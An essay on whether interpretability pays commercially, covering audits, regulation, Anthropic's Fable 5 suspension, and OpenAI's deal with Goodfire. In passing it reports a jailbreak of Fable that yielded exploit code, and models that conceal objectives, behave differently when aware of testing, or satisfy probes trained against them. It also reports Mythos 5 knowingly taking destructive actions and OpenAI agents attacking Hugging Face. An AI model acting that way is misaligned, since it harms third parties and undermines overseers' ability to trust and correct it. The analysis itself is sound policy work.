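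Most lenders can avoid the difficulty by using a language model to extract Maria's income and employment dates from her documents, checking those facts, and letting a scorecard make the decision. This gets much of the benefit of automation and keeps the reasons simple. A lender would pay for explanations of the language model's own decisions only if those decisions were better. If they earned the lender $50 more per application than the best model it could already explain, a reliable explanation would be worth at most $50 per application, before subtracting the cost of the language model.

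### Buying a claim that nobody can check

Cautious buyers might have other uses for insight into a model, and many could afford it. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. But buyers have no good way to tell whether a developer understands its model. A sales team can show an impressive diagram of one successful example, and any chatbot can write a convincing account of its own reasoning.

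George Akerlof described the consequences of this kind of ignorance in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. Suppose that real insight into a model is worth V to a buyer, that a false claim of insight is worth nothing, and that a share q of the developers making the claim are right. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most

qV

If real insight into a model is worth $100,000 to a buyer, but the buyer thinks a developer's claim to offer it has only a 30% chance of being true, the buyer will pay up to $30,000. A developer that has to spend $40,000 per customer to provide real insight would lose money at that price and stop offering it. Only developers making empty claims would remain, and buyers would learn to pay nothing for them. Real insight can therefore disappear from the market even though it is worth $60,000 more to each buyer than it costs to provide.

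An outside check could prevent this. If an auditor approves a share t of true claims and a share f of false ones, a buyer will pay the following for a claim that passes:

V × qt / (qt + (1 − q)f)

An auditor who approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones would raise the price from $30,000 to about $79,000, well above the developer's cost. If the auditor approved half of the false claims, the price would reach only about $43,500, leaving $3,500 above cost for the audit and profit. A certificate is therefore worth little unless the test behind it is hard to pass without real knowledge.

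Anthropic's experiment with Claude Haiku 3.5, in which AI agents had to discover a hidden motive, was an early version of such a test. An independent auditor could plant faults in copies of a developer's model and keep them secret. One team would search for them with the developer's interpretability tools and another with black-box methods, given the same time and money. A buyer would learn much more from the difference between their results than from a diagram. To make the comparison fair, the auditor should also give both teams the training data, since searching it removed the autoencoders' advantage in some of Anthropic's experiments.

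Auditors would need access to weights that developers guard closely. Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic will go ahead with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, without waiting for its rivals. But giving auditors access doesn't mean customers will see the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's published assessment. Customers may have to accept an auditor's verdict without seeing the reasons for it, which would mean trusting the auditor instead of the developer.

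Even an honest developer can misjudge how well it understands its models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Lawyers use this part of a prospectus to list things that could go wrong, so the warning isn't a forecast. Still, a company that gives investors this warning would find it hard to promise customers a complete view of its models.

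The developer could show its confidence in the model by offering a warranty. A bank that has run 10,000 tests without a serious error still has to allow for about 300 serious errors in a million decisions. Suppose the developer knew from studying the model that the true number was about 30. If it offered to pay $1,000 for each serious error, it would expect to lose $30,000, while a developer that relied only on the tests would have to plan for losses of up to $300,000. The better-informed developer could offer the warranty at a lower price, and the bank would not have to judge any claims about features or circuits.

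But the bank would be paying for reliability, and a developer that reached the same confidence through a million black-box tests could sell it the same warranty. Warranties also can't be relied on for the worst accidents, because the developer may not be able to pay. Nolan quotes a warning in the prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry.

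## Whether regulators could make it pay

A government that can keep a model off the market could make interpretability profitable without buying anything, by accepting evidence about the model's internals as a reason to let the developer start selling sooner. The evidence would be worth as much as the time it saved, and it would give the developer an edge if rivals had to wait longer.

### What a week of delay costs

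Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out at about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose that 80% of it came from recent models, which a government is most likely to hold up. If a delay wiped out all of that income, it would cost

0.8 × $17 billion ÷ 13 ≈ $1.05 billion a week

The real cost would be much lower, because most customers who can't have the newest model will keep paying for an older one. If they moved 80% of the affected spending to older models, Anthropic would lose about $210 million a week. It might not save much on computation during the delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which the company blames mainly on computing capacity it had bought under short-term commitments. A three-week delay would cost more than that loss.

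A delay also uses up part of the period in which a new model earns the most. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, argued in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes that developers earn back much of a frontier model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competition increases and margins shrink. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within four to five months of each other, so a week's delay would use up about 5% of a lead that long. The delay affects competition only if rivals can keep selling. If a government held up every developer for the same week, they would all lose money but their order would stay the same.

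A developer can estimate what its evidence is worth before a release:

value = p × d × c

Here p is the chance that a government delays the model's release, d is how many weeks the evidence takes off the delay, and c is the cost of each week of delay. If p is 25%, d is one week and c is $210 million, the evidence is worth about $50 million per release. But d will be zero if officials don't accept that kind of evidence. The best indication so far of what American officials accept is their treatment of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

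### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer restrictions and was for a small group of organisations that defend important software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the department's letter barred access by any foreign national, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept selling its older ones.

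The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

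Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a controlled product reaches the wrong people. Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

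All of the published evidence was about behaviour: what Fable could do, what other models could do and how often the new safeguard worked. None of it explained why Amazon's technique had succeeded. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard, but it did not promise evidence from model internals.

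Interpretability may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable's launch safeguard against cyberattacks was a cascade that began with a probe. Anthropic hasn't said whether the classifier it added in June works the same way. Even if it does, officials could judge the classifier by what it blocked. In one test, the launch safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to attack the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. An inspector can check such a figure without knowing whether the detector reads activations or text.

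The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic had already set Fable's safeguards to block many probably innocent requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Regulation could make interpretability profitable because, if a government requires a safeguard to stop 99% of a certain kind of attack, the developer with the most accurate detector will turn away the fewest legitimate customers. A probe might provide that accuracy, although Anthropic's published figures show more savings than gains in accuracy.

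The cost of the suspension is hard to estimate. Most of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion. The assumptions above would put the loss at about $140 million a week, or $390 million for the 19 days. That is probably too high, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have become dependent on it. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 144% that quarter.

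Officials may have considered more than technical evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If a delay has political causes, even a perfect understanding of the model may not shorten it.

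### Approval without published requirements

The administration had issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before it imposed the controls. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. It expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the controls turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system, because every developer had now seen what might happen if it didn't cooperate.

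OpenAI's next release supports this view. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The 12 days in between cost OpenAI less than a full suspension would have, because it could still sell to those partners. But Ball points out that investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that developers can sell to the whole world.

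The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it. Ball had already complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026). This uncertainty makes investing in evidence risky. A developer could spend a year learning to detect hidden goals in its models, only to find that officials want to know how often a particular jailbreak works.

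The government's power to hold up models may not last either. Just Security argued that the administration would need authority from Congress to require licences, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to act without it. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned whether export-control law could support the June order, and noted that in May 2025 the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. A developer facing an order with a weak legal basis might get its model back sooner by going to court than by studying activations. In June, however, Anthropic complied the same day, and the controls ended less than three weeks later.

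Anthropic has since proposed a scale on which developers and governments could grade jailbreaks. As Anthropic describes the draft, each jailbreak gets a score for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. The total determines a severity level from 0 to 4, but if the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level regardless of the others. A jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw would therefore have rated as serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but would rate as harmless today.

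Graders can assign all four scores from behaviour alone, but knowledge of internals might make some scores more accurate. Testers can show that a jailbreak works on five kinds of attack, and someone who understood its mechanism might be able to predict whether it will work on a sixth. The draft also lets graders raise the severity of a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a developer who knows the mechanism should be better at estimating how long the fix will take.

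Other proposals for American rules rely on outside evidence too. Tech Policy Press suggests that reviews cover tests for dangerous capabilities, changes made after the main training run, how the developer releases the model, how widely people use it, and incident reports. Interpretability tools might help detect the changes, as Goodfire's did with Olmo 3, but an agency could do the whole review without these tools.

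### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

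A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulated tasks, deliberate attacks on the model, and studies of how much a model helps people who want to cause harm. Developers can use all of these without examining a model's internals. Neither the Act nor the code makes evidence from internals a condition of selling a model.

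The Act could still come to require such evidence without an amendment, because it requires evaluations to reflect "the state of the art". If most leading developers started checking activations for hidden goals before each release, the Commission could argue that a developer who didn't wasn't meeting this requirement. A company with good tools would then have a reason to publish its methods and encourage others to treat them as standard, even though this would help rivals catch up.

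Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, evaluate models or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover activations. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, about what seven weeks of delay would cost at $210 million a week.

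The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Users of such a system must be able to interpret its output, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. This part of the Act is the closest to the market that Amodei described, but the EU has postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, developers may be able to comply by identifying the factors behind a decision, as lenders already do, without tracing the model's mechanisms.

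### Government as a funder and a buyer

The US government has been more willing to pay for interpretability research than to require it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

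Bau, McGrath and colleagues had asked for such support in their 2025 submission to the plan, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They compared interpretability to biochemistry, which let drug companies design medicines instead of guessing. They also warned that research on reasoning models was concentrating on China's DeepSeek R1, because outsiders could study its internals but not those of OpenAI's models. They had an interest in the outcome, since McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist and Bau directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research facility that the submission sought funding for.

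The plan's support helps the field but does little for any one developer, because the results of publicly funded research usually reach everyone, including rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government treat interpretability as a strategic priority, a category for research that companies may neglect because it "may not provide immediate commercial returns". This is a sensible reason for public funding, but it is in tension with the claim that interpretability will soon give a developer an advantage. The memo also suggests tax credits, prizes and commitments to buy early products, which could bring some of the benefit to individual companies.

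Its proposal on procurement would create a more direct incentive. Agencies would prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work, and could add an estimate of the risk from not understanding a system to its price. Suppose one developer offers a system for $10 million and another offers an equally capable but more opaque one for $9 million. If the agency estimates that the extra opacity adds $2 million in risk, it should treat the second bid as $11 million and choose the first. The first developer could charge up to $2 million more than its rival and still win.

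Calculating that $2 million would require a ranking of systems by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges nobody has. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing measures, but says this may be premature. A crude ranking could do harm. If an agency rewarded developers for the number of features they had labelled, it would get a lot of labels, many of them wrong, and would learn little about whether the system was safe.

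The government's record as a buyer is not encouraging either. Having a well-known interpretability team did not protect Anthropic in the dispute over permitted uses, and a procurement preference worth a few million dollars would not have protected it.

### Whether to require it

In his 2025 essay, Amodei opposed a law that would force developers to examine their models' internals. He thought the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He preferred requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought this would let companies learn from one another and let the public see which were behaving responsibly. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, disclosure could help but might not be enough to rank developers' efforts.

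Events since then have partly justified his caution. A law written in early 2025 might well have named sparse autoencoders, then the most prominent tool, just as Google DeepMind was making them a lower priority.

But a law could now specify a task without naming a tool. The most useful rule would require every frontier developer to estimate how much its models' awareness of being tested affects their safety test results, and to publish the method and the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record in Anthropic's usual alignment tests depended partly on this awareness, so it would have misled a regulator, and more tests of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. Anthropic now measures this awareness in its release reports and says that Mythos 5 doesn't always mention it in writing.

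Another argument for a mandate is that voluntary disclosure can put developers who study their models' internals at a disadvantage. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that interpretability analysis indicated the model was aware that it was crossing a line. A rival without interpretability tools could observe the same actions but would have no evidence of awareness to report, so its model might seem less alarming. If such evidence can delay a release, a company has a financial reason not to collect it. A requirement that applied to every developer would remove that reason.

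The case against a mandate is that internal evidence can be wrong, and official approval could make people trust it too much. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations before release and judged the overall alignment risk very low, but its audits missed the severity of the problem that the cybersecurity incidents later exposed. A law that had let Anthropic replace some behavioural tests with internal ones would probably have made this worse. For now, it seems reasonable to require developers to report internal findings alongside behavioural tests, but not to require them to pass an internal test.

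Whether a mandate would create an edge depends on how much developers differ in their ability to do the required analysis when it begins. If the analysis takes one company a week and another five weeks, the first gains four weeks on every release until the second catches up. The second could catch up sooner by hiring a contractor such as Goodfire or copying published methods. Rivals would also suspect any company that lobbied for such a rule of trying to raise their costs. They would have some reason to suspect Anthropic, because Amodei has talked openly about using interpretability to gain an advantage over them.

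### What an inspector would need

A developer that finds a fault inside its model can usually support the claim with other evidence, for example by creating a situation in which the fault should appear and checking whether it does. A finding that nothing is wrong is much harder to accept, but it is the one that could get a model released sooner.

An inspector would have to know how often the tool misses real faults. Say that before the inspection there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious hidden fault. If the tool detects a share t of such faults and raises a false alarm on a share f of sound models, the chance of a fault after a clean result is

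0.1 × (1 − t) / [0.1 × (1 − t) + 0.9 × (1 − f)]

If a tool has a false alarm rate of 5% and detects 90% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1.2%. If it detects only 15%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%, which is hardly worth a day's delay. Anthropic's agents with natural language autoencoders were close to the 15% detection rate when they searched for a planted motive without access to the training data. Repeated attempts would catch more faults but also produce more false alarms.

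Inspectors can measure these rates with planted faults, but only if those faults resemble real ones. Researchers can train a model to pursue a secret goal, but they know much less about faults that arise by accident, such as the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. A tool could do very well on planted faults and still miss the accidental ones, which matter most.

The inspector would also need to know how the developer had used the tool during training, since a model trained against a probe may have learned to satisfy it. An inspector could keep some tools secret, or require a log of every tool that influenced training. The log requirement would be easier to enforce if an evaluator worked inside the company.

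An explanation should also predict how the model's behaviour changes when someone alters its internals. If a developer says that a model refuses to help with an attack because it recognises the harm, suppressing the features that represent harm should make it refuse less often, while suppressing unrelated features should not. Inspectors should choose some of these interventions themselves, because a developer could report only the few that happened to work.

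Inspectors need access to activations to do any of this, but developers fear that access could help someone copy their models. Bau and colleagues propose NDIF's design as a possible solution. Outside researchers send their analysis code to a secure system that runs the model. The code can read and change activations, but the weights never leave the system, and the operator limits how much data researchers can download. The Commission or CAISI could use a similar arrangement to examine a closed model. They wouldn't need one for models with public weights.

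The inspector must then check that the findings apply to the product on sale. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so one analysis could cover both, whereas behavioural tests have to be repeated for each version. But when Fable's classifiers flag a request, most users get an answer from a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. An analysis of Fable's weights would not cover Opus or the classifiers, and Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time, as it did in June.

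Finally, the inspector and the developer would have to agree in advance on which results should delay a release. Anthropic's jailbreak scale is a first attempt to do this for behaviour, but there is no equivalent for activations. If a probe for deception is active on 2% of a model's answers, nobody can yet say whether the developer should withhold the model, release it with extra monitoring or release it as planned.

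## Whether one developer can keep the advantage

A developer that could show an inspector its model was safe would get to market sooner than its rivals until they learned to produce the same evidence. Every other advantage from interpretability also lasts only until rivals copy it. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a month running its models, and a probe cuts that by 6%, the rough estimate for Anthropic's safeguard. The developer saves $30 million a month, which it can keep or use to undercut rivals that still pay the full cost. If they copy the probe after four months, the advantage was worth $120 million, minus the cost of the research. The developer keeps saving money after that, but so do its rivals, and competition will probably force them all to pass most of the savings on to customers as lower prices.

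Probes have already spread among leading developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published their probe methods, and OpenAI screens some of its internal activity with activation classifiers. A company with a more accurate probe might still have an edge, but no leading developer gains an edge just by using probes.

### How findings spread

Findings about model internals spread most easily through papers. Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in 2023, OpenAI built a learned version into gpt-oss in 2025, and Xiaomi and MiniMax had both tested similar designs by 2026. None of these companies had to discover the effect. A developer that publishes a model's weights also reveals its architecture, so anyone who downloads a Qwen model with gated attention can see where the gates are. Closed developers can hide their designs, though employees who leave may take that knowledge with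 them.

Interpretability is a small field, and researchers move between companies. Chris Olah led a team at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Goodfire, where he is now chief scientist. Nick Cammarata moved from OpenAI to Goodfire. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Researchers must still protect a former employer's trade secrets, but they will remember which lines of work were a waste of time, and that alone could save a new employer months.

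Knowledge can also spread between developers through outside specialists, which is a newer route. In November 2026, METR, which had already studied Anthropic, became one of four organisations that OpenAI is letting examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. An assessor can still become more skilled through this work even if such rules stop it from handing over documents.

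### What slows them down

A rival that reads about a method still needs people and equipment to use it on a frontier model. Suppose a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers, called activations, per token, and each number takes two bytes to store. Saving every activation takes 2 megabytes per token, so a billion tokens would fill 2 million gigabytes. Researchers can avoid storing most of this, but only with software built for the purpose. Goodfire thought the engineering was difficult enough to publish a post in February 2026 about collecting activations from a model with a trillion weights. A developer with good internal tools and a team that knows how to use them could stay ahead of a rival that has read the same papers.

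Restricted access to weights is a harder barrier to overcome. Nobody outside Anthropic can trace a circuit in Claude without the company's permission, so academics and startups do most of their work on open models. What they learn may not hold for a closed model with a different architecture.

Findings about a single model are the easiest advantage to keep, but they also go out of date fastest. The list of mistranslated examples that caused Claude Opus 4.6 to reply in the wrong language was useful only to Anthropic, and only until Anthropic fixed the fault.

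If one company keeps an edge, it will probably be by finding faults in each new model faster than its rivals, rather than by holding a single secret about how models work. Finding faults quickly takes experience, which rivals can also acquire by hiring the right people or paying a specialist.

### OpenAI and Goodfire

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer of 2026 scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. In one publicly known case, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that after details of that attack came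 out, Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

The two companies discussed either a purchase or a partnership. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the report that Goodfire turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. That could mean that its owners expected a higher price later, or that its researchers thought they would do more good by working with several developers. People who had left large AI companies to start Goodfire may also not have wanted to return to one.

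On 16 November, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to examine the models' internals. Their main tasks are to monitor training runs, debug them and work on alignment. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

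Each organisation's access depends on its task and can include saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time. Narrow access weakens independent checks on a developer, but it also limits what an outsider could pass to a competitor.

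Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He is probably right, since an independent assessor would normally report to the public or a regulator, while Goodfire will report mainly to the engineers whose model it is studying. This gives OpenAI a commercial advantage, because its researchers can act on Goodfire's findings before anyone else reads about them.

The published version may also omit details. Apollo Research is checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer. It has agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Goodfire's terms are similar, rivals will learn which methods worked on a frontier model but not what OpenAI found or changed.

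### How much to infer from the price

Goodfire's investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February, and later that year OpenAI was considering spending at least four times as much. That is the largest known sum a frontier developer has considered for interpretability, and it suggests that the field has commercial value.

It is still modest by the standards of the industry. Anthropic takes in $5 billion of revenue in about 27 days at its third-quarter rate. A company of that size might pay $5 billion for something that will probably fail. If OpenAI thought there was a 10% chance that Goodfire's research would eventually be worth $50 billion to it, and a 90% chance that it would be worth nothing, the expected value would be

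0.1 × $50 billion = $5 billion

So the price is compatible with a belief that the commercial case for interpretability is very likely wrong.

Shorter delays could explain only part of Goodfire's price. If a week's delay cost OpenAI the $210 million estimated earlier for Anthropic, Goodfire would have had to save OpenAI about 24 weeks of delay to earn back its price, but OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted only 25 days in total. Goodfire might have earned it back over many years if serious incidents kept happening and its tools explained them well.

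Besides insight into language models, OpenAI would have paid for other things, such as a team that is hard to assemble, a business in scientific discovery, and the power to decide which of its competitors Goodfire could work for. That power may have mattered because one competitor, Anthropic, was already a shareholder. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes Amodei calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. Goodfire didn't name Anthropic among the investors in its February 2026 round, but The Information still describes the startup as backed by Anthropic. OpenAI would therefore have been sending money to its closest rival, since an investor with even 1% of Goodfire would have received about $50 million from a sale at $5 billion.

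Anthropic's early investment in Goodfire doesn't entitle it to see what Goodfire learns at OpenAI. The investment is odd for a company seeking a unique advantage, because Goodfire described its platform in that same announcement as "universal" and "model-agnostic", and planned to work with frontier developers generally. It fits better with Amodei's appeal to OpenAI and Google DeepMind to take interpretability more seriously, which OpenAI has now done with Goodfire's help.

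### Why a supplier might refuse exclusivity

Goodfire had a commercial reason to stay independent. Say that its tools are worth g a year to a developer whose rivals also have them, and g + e to a developer that has them alone, where e is the extra profit from being ahead. With n developers as customers, Goodfire can charge at most ng in total. An exclusive deal can bring in at most g + e, so it pays better only if

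g + e > ng, which is the same as e > (n − 1)g

If the tools are worth $100 million a year to each of four developers, an exclusive deal would earn Goodfire more than selling to all four only if exclusivity itself were worth more than another $300 million a year to the buyer. Goodfire's refusal is consistent with a belief that exclusivity is worth less than that, which would be evidence against a unique advantage. But this calculation assumes the tools remain worth $100 million to each developer when all four have them. If competition forced developers to pass their savings on to customers, each would pay Goodfire less for tools that everyone had, and an exclusive deal would look better.

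This is weak evidence, since Goodfire may have expected to be worth more in a few years. Goodfire also said in February that it engaged "deeply and selectively" and wanted a few partners for custom frontier models. It could still sign an exclusive agreement for one kind of work, such as training, while selling monitoring tools to anyone. The public terms of the OpenAI agreement include no promise to avoid working with OpenAI's competitors.

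OpenAI went ahead without owning Goodfire, so it evidently thought the help was worth having even if others could get it too.

### Why Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has made public much of what a competitor would want to know about its interpretability methods. It released code for tracing circuits, explained how to train natural language autoencoders, and published the design of its probe cascade along with the cost savings.

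One explanation is that little money was at stake. Anthropic withholds information when it chooses to, as its deletions from METR's assessment showed, and like its rivals it keeps its training methods largely secret. If interpretability research were as valuable as those methods, Anthropic would probably guard it as closely. Amodei's remark that the work had no commercial value for about four years fits this explanation well.

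The other explanation is that publishing brings benefits that outweigh the loss. Researchers like to publish, and many would turn down a job where they couldn't. Outsiders improve published tools and find mistakes in them. Amodei also wants other companies to adopt safety practices, which is hard if they don't know about them. A regulator is more likely to accept evidence from a method that many laboratories have tested. A company could have all these reasons to publish even commercially valuable work.

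The probe cascade fits the second explanation better, because it clearly saves money. But Anthropic may have given up less by publishing it than the size of the saving suggests. Google DeepMind published its own cheap probes and cascade in the same year, so a rival was already reaching the same idea. A company that publishes a method gives up only the time its rivals would have needed to develop it themselves, which may be a few months for something as simple as a linear probe.

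Each explanation probably applies to different work. The studies of how Claude finds the capital of Texas had scientific value but little that a competitor could sell, while the probe cascade had commercial value that would have been hard to protect. We can't tell from either example what Anthropic would do with a finding that made its models much more capable and that nobody else was close to making.

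### What developers may be holding back

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has used a secret finding about model internals to build a better model. The public record would look much the same if one had, because companies have the most reason to hide their most valuable findings. So the published cases probably understate what interpretability can do for capability, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

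Such findings could be in the material deleted from METR's assessment, or in safeguards that developers describe only in outline, such as OpenAI's activation classifiers. Companies have good reason to keep the details of safeguards from attackers, so secrecy about a safeguard is poor evidence that it gives the company a commercial edge.

A change in what Anthropic publishes would be more informative. Early in 2025, Amodei said that the company published all of its interpretability work. If it began withholding general methods unrelated to security, that would suggest the work had become worth protecting. A drop in the number of papers alone would not suggest this, because the team now spends more time on incidents and unreleased models, which Anthropic has other reasons to keep private.

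### Developers that publish their weights

If in-house interpretability gave a large advantage, companies without much of it should be falling behind in ways that their other disadvantages can't explain. Chinese labs that publish their models' weights are a useful test, although some of them do more interpretability research than they are known for.

Chinese companies use published findings, as Xiaomi did with attention sinks. Alibaba's Qwen team cited earlier work on the same problem, then published a gated design that American developers can copy. Knowledge about attention, at least, has travelled in both directions, and Chinese companies have done some of the best-documented work on it.

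Outsiders also study open-weight models for free, as Cammarata did with a Qwen model and other researchers did with DeepSeek R1. A company that publishes weights thus gets the kind of findings about its own model that a closed developer has to pay for. Its rivals can read these findings too, but they have less use for them.

This free research is more limited when a developer withholds its training data. Goodfire could trace Olmo 3's faults to particular training examples because Ai2 had released the data and tools from the later stages of training. Alibaba and DeepSeek usually publish weights without the training data, so outsiders can find a strange feature in one of their models but can't search the data that produced it. The company needs its own researchers to do that.

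Nobody has shown that any of these laboratories has lost ground because it did too little interpretability research. Where they trail the leading American developers, US restrictions on advanced chip sales to China are a simpler explanation, because most of the largest known efficiency gains grow with computing power. A fair test would need two developers with similar computing power and data but very different interpretability teams, and no such pair has published enough to compare.

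Developers of open models may have less to gain from some interpretability tools. A probe saves money for whoever runs the model, and many customers run open models on their own computers or rent them from a cloud company. Anyone who hosts the model can access its activations and train a probe on them without asking the developer.
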